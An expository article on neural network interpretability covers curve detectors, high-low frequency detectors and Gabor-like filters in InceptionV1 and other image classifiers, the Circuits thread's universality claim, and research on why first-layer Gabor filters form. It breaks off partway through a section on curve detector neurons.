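# Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and Gabor-like filters across image classifiers

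## What the Circuits thread claimed about InceptionV1 and other networks

Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and Gabor-like filters are kinds of unit that form inside neural networks trained to classify photographs. A curve detector responds to a curved boundary at a particular orientation. A high-low frequency detector responds where fine detail on one side meets coarse or smooth detail on the other, as along the edge of a sharp object in front of a blurred background. A Gabor-like filter is a small striped pattern that responds to an edge or grating at one angle. These units emerge during training without anyone programming them in, as an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions about labelled pictures. The labels are names such as "Siberian husky" and don't describe curves or stripes.

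Much of the detailed work on these features comes from the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The series ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series on language models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in the opening essay, *Zoom In*, that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth serious investigation. The group, then at OpenAI, tried to work out piece by piece what one network, InceptionV1, computes. They suspected that at least some of what they found would also appear in other networks.

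### Convolution, neurons and receptive fields

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1 in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet, which was also their team's name in that year's ImageNet challenge. The network won the challenge's classification task, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel.

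A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. One such set of weights, together with the map of responses it produces, is a channel. The Circuits thread usually calls a channel a neuron, because the same weights at another position detect the same thing somewhere else in the picture. The response of neuron j at position p is

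y_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ij(d) · x_i(p + d))

Here x_i(p + d) is the response of neuron i in the layer below, at an offset d from p, w_ij(d) is the weight connecting it to neuron j, and b_j is a constant. Activity in neuron i at that offset excites neuron j if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The outer function, max(0, ·), is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The weights between any two neurons form a small grid, such as five by five, and much of the thread consists of interpreting these grids.

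The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect one of its responses. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where k_l is the width of the window in layer l and s_l its stride, the number of positions by which the window moves at each step. Where several paths lead to the same neuron, the widest one counts (provided the paths are aligned). InceptionV1 has max-pooling steps between some of its early layers, which keep only the largest response in each three-by-three patch and halve the resolution, and these widen the field too. For the layer called mixed3a the sum runs 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 32 = 59 pixels: the terms after the 1 come from the seven-by-seven convolution, a pooling step, the three-by-three convolution, another pooling step and the five-by-five convolution.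 The same arithmetic, applied to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, gives the last column below.

| Layer | Window | Neurons | Positions | Receptive field, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, side by side | 256 | 28×28 | 59 pixels |
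| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, side by side | 480 | 28×28 | 91 pixels |

These five layers contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network's roughly 10,000 by Distill's count. The Gabor-like filters are in conv2d0, the high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, and the thread's most closely studied curve detectors are in mixed3b.

The pixel figures are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that the part of the field with real influence has a Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical width. Olah and colleagues report that the curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius would be about 120 pixels across, too wide for the 91-pixel field, so the neuron only ever receives an arc.

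Each of the two "mixed" layers runs four branches in parallel and stacks their outputs. In the branches with larger windows, a one-by-one convolution first reduces the input channels to a much smaller number; in mixed3a, it reduces 192 channels to 16 before the five-by-five convolution. To show the weights between two neurons in these branches, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two convolutions together and present the product as a single grid. They acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU between the two convolutions.

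The InceptionV1 design is distinct from any one trained copy of it. Szegedy and colleagues entered the 2014 contest with an ensemble of seven networks, each with its own weights. Six had the same layout and differed in how training images were sampled. The Circuits thread's findings about particular neurons apply to one set of weights, so the question of whether those neurons recur arises even for a second training run of the same design.

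### Finding out what a neuron responds to

A grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to. One way to find out is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick the ones that activate a neuron most, called its dataset examples. These show real variety, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the neuron moderately or weakly. But when two features usually appear together, dataset examples can't show which one the neuron responds to. If most pictures of fur are pictures of dogs, a fur detector and a dog detector will have similar dataset examples.

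Feature visualisation builds an image that excites a chosen neuron instead of finding one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's response, adjust the image slightly in that direction, and repeat. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the response. Without constraints, this produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore penalise fine noise, or jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps so that only patterns robust to small changes survive, or restrict the search to images that a second, generative model can produce. The last option gives the most realistic images but makes it hardest to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the constraint.

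Two neurons from later layers show how researchers can use each method to correct the other. A plain visualisation of unit 143 in layer mixed4a contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that fur texture was a better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour happened to resemble dog fur. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and neither method reveals anything that these share. The thread calls such neurons polysemantic.

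When visualisations of neurons in two networks look alike, the neurons share a strongest stimulus, but their responses to weaker stimuli could still differ.

### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Often one neuron is enough to represent a feature, but a network can also spread a feature over several neurons that mainly do something else, which they call superposition. Features in adjacent layers, joined by the weights between them, form circuits. They claimed that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". They also claimed universality, meaning that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

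Olah and colleagues called all of these claims speculative but stated them strongly anyway. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was worth stating a strong version of an idea even at that risk. They did not present all of their claims as new, since others had already suggested that networks contain meaningful features and that different networks converge on similar ones.

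Universality differs from the thread's other claims because testing it requires more than one network. A claim about a circuit can be tested directly in the network that contains it, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. Olah and colleagues accepted that circuits research could survive if universality were false, but they thought the purpose of the work would change. If the strongest form of universality is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on any model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over between models and others wouldn't.

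### The evidence offered for universality

Olah and colleagues started from the widely accepted view that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters. They asked whether it would be surprising, if later layers also contain meaningful features, for the same features to form in those layers across different networks and connect in the same ways.

Earlier research had shown that separately trained networks develop highly correlated neurons and similar hidden representations. "Zoom In" cautioned that correlated neurons can detect different things. For example, a detector of fur texture in one network and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies in another would rise and fall together across ordinary photographs. A proper demonstration would require researchers to characterise several features, then show rigorously that those features, and not merely correlated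 ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, they would have to match features across networks in several successive layers, then check that the weights joining the matched features follow the same pattern in every network.

What they had in March 2020 fell well short of this, and they said so, calling the evidence "anecdotal" and explaining that they had not yet put enough work into comparing models. The essay shows pictures of curve detectors and of high-low frequency detectors in four networks:

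- AlexNet, the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues from 2012
- InceptionV1 itself
- VGG19, a deeper and more uniform stack of convolutions
- ResNetV2-50, a residual network, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output

In the text they add that a couple of low-level features also seem to form in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 (a collection of scene photographs) instead of ImageNet, and, repeatedly, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet. Elsewhere in the essay they make the stronger claim that curve detectors appear in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined, but they don't say how many models they examined.

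By their own standard, Olah and colleagues give uneven evidence. They list seven lines of argument that InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves, but offer only visualisations for the other networks. Similar visualisations are better evidence than a correlation alone, since the optimisation shows what drives each neuron, but they do not show how completely each family covers the range of orientations or whether the neurons also respond to something else. The essay gives no evidence about circuits in other networks, because the weights it displays come from InceptionV1. The range of tasks is also narrow, since the networks all classify photographs, by either scene or object. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was likely true, but did not know whether the apparent universality of a few low-level features was "the exception or the rule".

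### The comparison that did not appear

The researchers planned a fuller comparison between models. They first meant to cover curve detectors in a single paper, then split it into three, on the neurons' behaviour, the circuits that build them, and the comparison. The study of behaviour came out in 2020. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published on 30 January 2021, described how InceptionV1 builds the neurons. A separate article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), had come out three days earlier.

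The comparison between models seems never to have been published, at least not in the thread. As of March 2026, the contents page at Distill still describes the first curve article as the first of three and says that more articles are coming. None of the nine articles listed there compares curve detectors between networks. The closest is an article on horizontal bands in the final-layer weights of common vision models, which is a different phenomenon. The contributions note in *Curve Circuits* divides the work into the behaviour of the curve neurons and how they are built, and does not mention a further part.

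The Circuits thread seems more likely to have stopped publishing because of a change of interest than because its journal closed, though nobody involved appears to have given a reason. The thread had been quiet since April when Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on 2 July 2021, citing burnout among its volunteer editors. The announcement also expressly allowed published threads to keep adding articles. By December, the thread's successor was publishing on transformers.

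### Three questions about recurrence

The missing article matters because "the same thing forms in other networks" can mean more than one thing, and evidence for one meaning does not support another.

Whether a feature recurs in another network depends only on the responses there, however the network computes them. For one of InceptionV1's curve detectors to recur, the other network must have a neuron or direction that responds to curves of the same orientation and does not respond to stimuli that fail to activate the InceptionV1 detector.

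Two networks can compute the same response in different ways. One might build a long curve from short curves detected a layer earlier, while another might build it directly from edges at gradually changing angles. Visualisations of the two curve detectors might be hard to tell apart. Only the weights between features already matched across the two networks can show whether they use the same method.

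An explanation of InceptionV1 is a claim about one network, so whether it is correct does not depend on whether other networks are similar. Suppose that every vision network had the same weights between its early and late curve detectors, and that researchers had misjudged which of those weights make the late detectors respond to curves. They would then find the pattern they expected in every network and misread it each time.

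## Gabor-like filters in the first layer and why they form

Hardly anyone disputes that Gabor-like filters recur across vision models. Olah and colleagues treated this as settled, and reported that the first convolutional layer of every vision model they had looked at consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters. It is less obvious why networks with different designs, starting weights and tasks all learn them.

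### The filter and its formula

A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its borders. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines it as a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. In a common notation, its weight at the point (x, y), measured from the centre, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

with u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

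Here u is the distance across the stripes and v the distance along them. The orientation θ sets the direction in which light and dark alternate, and the wavelength λ is the combined width of one light stripe and one dark one. The exponential is the envelope, whose width depends on σ. An aspect ratio γ below 1 makes the patch longer along the stripes than across them. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses a bank of 42 Gabor filters with an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four visible oscillations, because physiologists had found receptive fields of roughly that form in early visual cortex.

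Changing the phase φ shifts the stripes while the envelope stays in place. At φ = 0, a light stripe runs through the centre with a dark one on either side, so the filter responds best to a thin light line. At φ = 90 degrees, one side of the centre is light and the other is dark, so the filter responds best to an edge. Adding 180 degrees to any phase multiplies every weight by −1, which swaps light and dark.

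Marcelja in 1980 and Daugman in 1985 found that the Gabor function models simple cells well. These are neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge of one orientation at one place. Their work is part of the reason engineers adopted Gabor filters for computer vision.

Each of the 64 filters in conv2d0, the first layer of InceptionV1, has a seven-by-seven grid of weights for each of red, green and blue. Training can set these 147 weights to any values, because the network has no Gabor formula built in. Most researchers call a learned filter Gabor-like because it looks like a Gabor function. Such a filter has roughly the same stripes in all three colours, so it responds to changes in brightness. A colour-contrast filter has different weights for different colours, and responds where one colour changes to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow.

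### Opposite-sign pairs and complex Gabor units

In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with the same weights but opposite signs. This is probably because the ReLU discards negative outputs. A filter that responds to an edge with light on the right produces a negative output when the light is on the left, and the opposite filter detects those edges.

Suppose a filter has only two weights, −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. If the left pixel has brightness 1 and the right pixel brightness 4, the sum is 4 − 1 = +3. If the two are swapped, the sum is 1 − 4 = −3. A filter with the opposite signs gives −3 at the first edge and +3 at the second. A unit in the next layer that adds both outputs with equal positive weights responds equally to both edges, because it receives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) = 3 + 0 = 3 at the first and ReLU(−3) + ReLU(3) = 0 +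 3 = 3 at the second. Without the ReLU, the two sums would cancel to zero at every edge.

The Circuits thread calls units of this kind complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. They form in InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, which is a one-by-one convolution, so a single weight connects each conv2d0 channel to each conv2d1 unit. Positive weights from both filters in an opposite pair are enough to make a unit respond whichever side is dark.

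Complex Gabors also tolerate small shifts in the position of the edge. Some of this tolerance must come from the max-pooling step between the two layers, and the rest comes from adding several filters of similar orientation. When a striped pattern moves across a Gabor filter of matching wavelength, the filter's sum varies as cos δ, where δ is the displacement expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for one wavelength. A single filter followed by a ReLU gives no response over half of the cycle. Two opposite filters, each followed by a ReLU, add up to |cos δ|, which covers both halves but still falls to zero a quarter of a wavelength from the best position. Adding a second pair, shifted by that quarter wavelength, gives |cos δ| + |sin δ|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. The filters of InceptionV1 are some way from this ideal case.

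### The messy first layer of InceptionV1

The Circuits researchers described the filters in conv2d0 as "messy". Most are recognisably Gabor or colour-contrast filters, but they are less clean than those in other models, including the version of the same architecture in TF-Slim, a TensorFlow library.

They guessed that the training signal did not reach the early layers very well, though they added that they had no way of knowing. Training passes gradients of the error backwards from the last layer to the first to work out how each weight should change, and in a deep network these gradients can be weak or erratic by the time they arrive. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, before researchers adopted batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks much easier to train. The comparison with TF-Slim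 fits this guess but doesn't confirm it, since the two copies may differ in several details of their training. InceptionV1 is the network studied most closely in the thread, but its Gabor-like filters, the most widely shared feature family, are untidy.

### Similar filters from sparse coding

Such filters also arise outside neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field found them with sparse coding, an algorithm that uses neither labels nor a classification task. As Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) describe in *Structuring Sparsity*, the algorithm recovered the oriented, localised receptive fields of the primary visual cortex from only natural images and a sparsity requirement.

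Sparse coding tries to describe each small image patch as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. If x is the patch, d_i the patterns and a_i the amount of each pattern in the sum, the quantity to minimise is

E = ‖x − Σ_i a_i d_i‖² + β Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, S is a penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient, for example |a_i|, and β sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The procedure goes as follows:

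1. Start with a dictionary of random patterns.
2. Take a patch from a photograph and, with the dictionary fixed, find the coefficients that make E smallest.
3. With those coefficients fixed, change each pattern slightly in the direction that reduces the remaining error.
4. Keep the patterns from growing, since otherwise the algorithm could shrink the penalty just by using larger patterns with smaller coefficients.
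5. Repeat over many patches until the dictionary settles.

The penalty Σ|a_i| favours edges. Suppose that one dictionary can reproduce a patch with a single coefficient of 2, while another needs four coefficients of 1. If the patterns in each dictionary have unit length and are at right angles to one another, both sums have the same energy, since 2² = 4 × 1². But the penalty is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Photographs consist largely of smooth regions with occasional sharp boundaries. A localised edge pattern can account for a boundary almost by itself, whereas it takes many waves that fill the whole patch to produce the same boundary. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* gives a similar reason to expect sparse Gabor responses in natural images, with most coefficients close to zero and a few strong ones at edges.

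Learning patterns from natural images can also produce a counterpart to the second layer's units. Fel and colleagues point to later work by Hyvärinen and Hoyer, who learned groups of patterns instead of single ones and recovered the phase tolerance of complex cells.

In sparse coding, the statistics of photographs and pressure for a sparse description are enough to produce Gabor-like patterns. This can't establish that classifiers acquire their filters for the same reason, because the loss function of an ordinary classifier has no term for reconstruction or sparsity. To find out why the filters form in a classifier, researchers have to change one thing about its training and look at the first layer again.

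### Training on random labels

The task is the easiest factor to remove. Researchers give each training image a fixed random label, so an image's content doesn't help predict its label. A large enough network can still memorize the training set.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network with 200 first-layer filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They showed the two sets of filters side by side, without measuring how similar they are, and took them as a sign that the network uses patterns shared between images even when the labels are meaningless. As further evidence, they found that after one pass through randomly labelled data, some images were consistently easier to fit than others across 100 starting points.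 When they replaced the images with noise, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, supplied a measurement. They first computed the principal components of the image patches, which are the patterns u_i that account for most of the variation between patches. In photographs, each of these is concentrated in a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The energy profile of a layer with K filters w_k then records how strongly the filters as a group respond to each component:

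e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The profile is roughly flat before training and peaks at intermediate frequencies afterwards. Profiles from networks of the same design with different starting weights correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and profiles from two different designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. The correlation between a trained network's profile and that of its own starting weights was close to zero. Chowers and Weiss compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels and found correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

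The need for accurate classification can't explain why first layers usually favour intermediate frequencies. Chowers and Weiss fixed the first layer of deep VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained everything above it on CIFAR-10. Performance barely changed, evidently because the later layers learned to compensate.

This is strong evidence about frequencies but much weaker evidence about Gabor filters. Mixing the filters together by any rotation of the set leaves the energy profile unchanged, but could turn a bank of Gabors into filters with no visible stripes. Many of the networks in the study also have first-layer filters only three pixels wide, which is too small for a recognisable Gabor. Arpit and colleagues' picture is still the more direct evidence for the shape of the filters under random labels.

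### Deriving the first layer from symmetry

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) partly explain why training on random labels produces an orderly first layer, using a proof based on symmetry. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and that the labels are random.

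The simplest case is one in which every principal component of the data has a different variance. Reverse the sign of one component, u_i, in every input. A Gaussian distribution looks exactly the same after this reflection. So does the distribution of the starting weights, and the labels have nothing to do with the inputs in the first place. Gradient descent on reflected data with reflected starting weights leads to reflected final weights. A trained filter w must therefore be exactly as likely as its reflection. If w_i is the part of w along u_i, then for any other component j

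E[w_i w_j] = E[(−w_i) w_j] = −E[w_i w_j]

and the only number equal to its own negative is zero. The different parts of the filters are uncorrelated, which means that the covariance matrix of the trained filters has the same principal components as the data. The result doesn't depend on the architecture above the first layer, the number of labels or the learning rate.

The principal components of photographs are waves for a related reason. A patch is about as likely to come from one place in a picture as from another, so the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are and in what direction. Waves suit this symmetry because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. If we reverse all the signs at once in the argument above, we also find that a filter and its negative are equally likely. This may be related to the opposite-sign pairs, although equal likelihood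 doesn't guarantee that any particular filter has a partner in the same network.

Real photographs are not Gaussian, so the proof applies to them only approximately. Maennel and colleagues tested the result on 70 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and found that the principal components of the filters closely resembled those of the image patches. They found the same alignment with true labels, and suggested that this is because a 3×3-pixel patch contains almost no information about what is in the picture. They noted that the alignment is hard to see in individual filters and appears only in the statistics of many filters.

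Symmetry fixes the components but not how strongly the filters respond to each of them. Chowers and Weiss derived the strengths for a simplified network with two layers and no ReLU, in which the labels are uncorrelated with each component of the patches. Write s_i for the strength of component i in the training patches, η for the learning rate and t for the number of training steps. Apart from a small random remainder, the energy profile is then

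e_i ∝ s_i · (1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t) / (η²s_i²)

Coarse patterns are stronger than fine detail in photographs, so s_i falls as frequency rises. The table gives values of the formula for three made-up components with η = 1.

| Training steps | Coarse (s² = 0.5) | Intermediate (s² = 0.05) | Fine (s² = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 44.4 |

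At first the filters respond mostly to the strongest components of the images. With unlimited training they would respond to each component in inverse proportion to its strength, which is called whitening and removes the correlations between neighbouring positions. Training stops between these two stages, when the filters respond most to intermediate frequencies. With the number of training steps adjusted to fit, the formula correlated at 0.90 or above with the average profiles of real networks, including five trained on ImageNet. The filters also did part of the whitening. The correlation between positions ten pixels apart was above 0.5 for pixel values and around 0.2 for the responses of the trained first layer.

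Both derivations use only correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations explain why first layers contain waves of certain frequencies, but not why each filter should contain one wave in one place, because a set of waves that fill the whole window can have the same covariance as a set of localised Gabors. Sparse coding produces localised patterns because its penalty is sensitive to more than pairwise correlations. Chowers and Weiss note that removing all redundancy from natural images, not just linear correlations, does lead to Gabor filters. Neither they nor Maennel and colleagues identify what makes the filters localised in an ordinary classifier.

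Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, uses symmetry differently. He relates the variety of receptive fields to the geometric changes, such as rotation and stretching, that an image undergoes when an object or observer moves. If a picture rotates by 30 degrees, a filter rotated by the same amount gives the response that the original filter gave before. A visual system that must handle all rotations can therefore use the same filter at many orientations. This is a good reason for filters to come in families, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds them.

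### Changing the images

If the statistics of photographs are so important, a network should not need many photographs. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, went as far as using one. They cut a single large picture into more than a million overlapping crops, which they rotated, flipped, rescaled and recoloured, and trained AlexNet on these without human labels. They tried three training methods:

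- BiGAN, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones
- RotNet, which predicts how far someone has turned a picture
- DeepCluster, which sorts images into groups by the network's own features and then learns to predict the groups

The first-layer filters were "Gabor-like edge detectors and various color blobs", similar to those from ordinary supervised training. They were also about as useful for classification. A linear classifier given only the first layer's output reached 20.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when that layer was trained with DeepCluster on one photograph, compared with 19.3 per cent when it was trained with full supervision and 11.6 per cent when it was random.

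The crops were essential. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a first layer trained on 50,000 identical copies of one image scored 57.9 per cent, against 57.8 for a random first layer. Random rescaling alone raised the score to 67.9 per cent. So a network needs training data with edges in many positions and sizes, but a single street scene or drawing contains plenty of them.

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) describes a ResNet-50 trained to classify fractals generated from formulas. Its first-layer filters looked clearly different from those of networks trained on ImageNet or Places365, but they were still usable. Keeping them fixed while retraining the rest of the network on photographs lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.8 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The difference in appearance is the best evidence in these experiments that the usual filters depend on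 training with natural images, though it too rests on looking at pictures of filters. Colour may explain some of the difference, because the standard fractals are grey, as the later paper *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) points out.

Networks trained on images other than photographs can also learn striped filters. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) describes three networks trained on brain scans, one to tell male from female brains and two on tasks involving different kinds of artificial lesion. Feature visualisations of the first layer showed wavy stripes in all three networks, though the paper illustrates only three randomly chosen filters per layer. The boundaries between tissues in brain scans may be enough to produce these stripes.

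### Changing the architecture

Some engineers use hand-designed filters instead of learning them. The recognition model in *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025) begins with a fixed bank of Gabor filters at four orientations. Asano and colleagues compared fixed filters with learned ones by replacing the first two layers of AlexNet with a scattering transform, a fixed arrangement of Gabor-like wavelets, and training the remaining layers on ImageNet.

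| First two layers | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Full supervision | 59.4% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 52.5% |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 51.4% |
| RotNet, one photograph | 49.5% |
| Scattering transform | 49.2% |
| Random weights | 42.6% |

Fixed wavelets clearly outperform random weights here, but they close less than half of the gap between random weights and full supervision. This seems to conflict with Chowers and Weiss, who found that a random first layer did not reduce a deep network's accuracy. Asano and colleagues, however, fixed two layers instead of one, in a shallower network and on a harder dataset, so fewer layers remained and they had more to compensate for. Whether Gabor-like filters improve accuracy probably depends on the size of the network that follows them.

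Convolution itself might also account for some of the resemblance between networks and brains. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on versions of ImageNet with between 2 and 64 broad classes, and compared them with a network trained on the usual 1,000. They tested whether pairs of images that produce similar responses in each network also produce similar activity in the brain. Training made little difference to the match with early visual areas, and an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex of macaques best. Mehta and Bonner attribute this to the structure that convolution and pooling impose. But an untrained network has random filters without stripes, so a network can match the visual cortex by this measure without any Gabor filters, and the measure can't show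 why those filters form.

Vision transformers are a better test of whether the sliding window matters, because they don't have one. A typical vision transformer cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap and applies the same linear filters to each. The proof by Maennel and colleagues covers fully connected layers as well as convolutional ones, so these filters should line up with the principal components in the same way, at least under random labels. There is less evidence on the shape of individual patch filters. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* reports that a transformer trained on coloured fractals learns features related to colour, but this doesn't establish whether it learns oriented edges.

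There is somewhat better evidence that the early part of a transformer stores little about individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers attached small classifiers at different depths of a transformer trained on ImageNet and trained them to predict random labels. The classifier after the first block got almost none of the labels right, while those after later blocks got many right. If the same holds for the patch filters, they reflect what images have in common.

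### What the training task still determines

Gradient descent on small patches of photographs, with no informative labels, is enough to produce the shared preference for intermediate frequencies. It is probably enough to produce oriented, striped filters too, though the evidence for this consists of pictures and results from a different algorithm, sparse coding. Gabor-like filters can develop without training on 1,000 object categories, and a network can classify well without them.

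The training task has more influence on the mixture of filters. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018), the original RotNet paper, an AlexNet learned mostly oriented edge filters, which were more varied than those of a supervised AlexNet. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which introduced DeepCluster, reports that most of an AlexNet's first-layer filters responded only to colour when the network received ordinary RGB images. Edge detectors appeared when it received images processed with a Sobel filter, which brings out changes in brightness. First layers therefore contain Gabor and colour-contrast filters across many training methods, but in different proportions.

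A task can also override the usual pattern if its labels depend on the fine structure of patches. Chowers and Weiss constructed such a task by sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes according to how much of one principal component they contained. The correlation between the resulting energy profile and the one from random labels dropped to around zero. Labels usually have so little effect on the first layer because ordinary object categories have almost no correlation with single components.

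General image statistics account for less of what the deeper layers learn. The table shows Asano and colleagues' measurements of how well a linear classifier recognises ImageNet categories from each layer of AlexNet.

| Training of AlexNet | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
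| DeepCluster, 1.28 million images | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| Full supervision | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Training on one photograph works as well as training on a million images for the first layer and nearly as well for the second, but much less well from the third layer onwards. Labels make a difference from the second layer, and by the fifth they account for a gap of 20 points. These scores are for whole layers of a different network, so we can't tell from them which of InceptionV1's features would still form without labels. They suggest that an explanation of Gabor filters based on correlations within small patches won't apply unchanged to curve detectors, which form several layers later and respond to much larger parts of the image.

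## Curve detectors: what they respond to and where they have been found

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten curve detectors. Each responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, as long as they are close to its preferred orientation, and the response weakens gradually as a curve turns away from that orientation. A family of curve detectors has to cover all 360 degrees, because rotating an arch by 180 degrees turns it into a bowl, whereas a straight line looks the same after that rotation.

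The Circuits researchers chose curve detectors as a test case for the disputed idea that neurons track properties a person can name. Most people in the field accept that networks have edge detectors, but many doubt that they have detectors for ears or cars, and curves lie somewhere in between. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the detectors are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. The study took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week.

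"Curve Detectors" separates four claims about these neurons. The first is that curves themselves cause each neuron to fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves. The second is that each neuron responds to curves whatever their radius or colour. The third is that it doesn't also respond to something unrelated, and the fourth is that the family together covers every orientation.

### Earlier and later curve units

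Curve-sensitive neurons first appear in conv2d2, two layers before mixed3b. Some, which the researchers call concentric curves, respond to several small nested arcs with the same orientation. Others, called combed edges, respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. Both types have what the researchers call echoes, meaning that a neuron that responds to arches, for example, also responds weakly to bowls, which are arches rotated 180 degrees.

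The detectors in mixed3a respond to single curves and look much like those in mixed3b, but they have echoes that the mixed3b detectors lack. The mixed3b detectors receive much of their input from those in mixed3a, through weights that also suppress curves facing the wrong way.

In the next layer, mixed4a, it becomes hard to say what counts as a curve detector. Unit 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it has puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers prefer to describe it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they admit this is a judgement call.

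### Photographs and hand labels

Images optimised to excite the mixed3b neurons always showed curves, even when the optimisation also rewarded differences between the images. This is good evidence that curves cause the strongest responses, but it is less informative about weak responses.

The weaker responses were studied using photographs, with a focus on one neuron, 3b:379, in layer mixed3b. It fires on 11 per cent of the dataset. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so it is usually well below the firing threshold. Its positive responses follow an exponential distribution, so strong ones are very rare.

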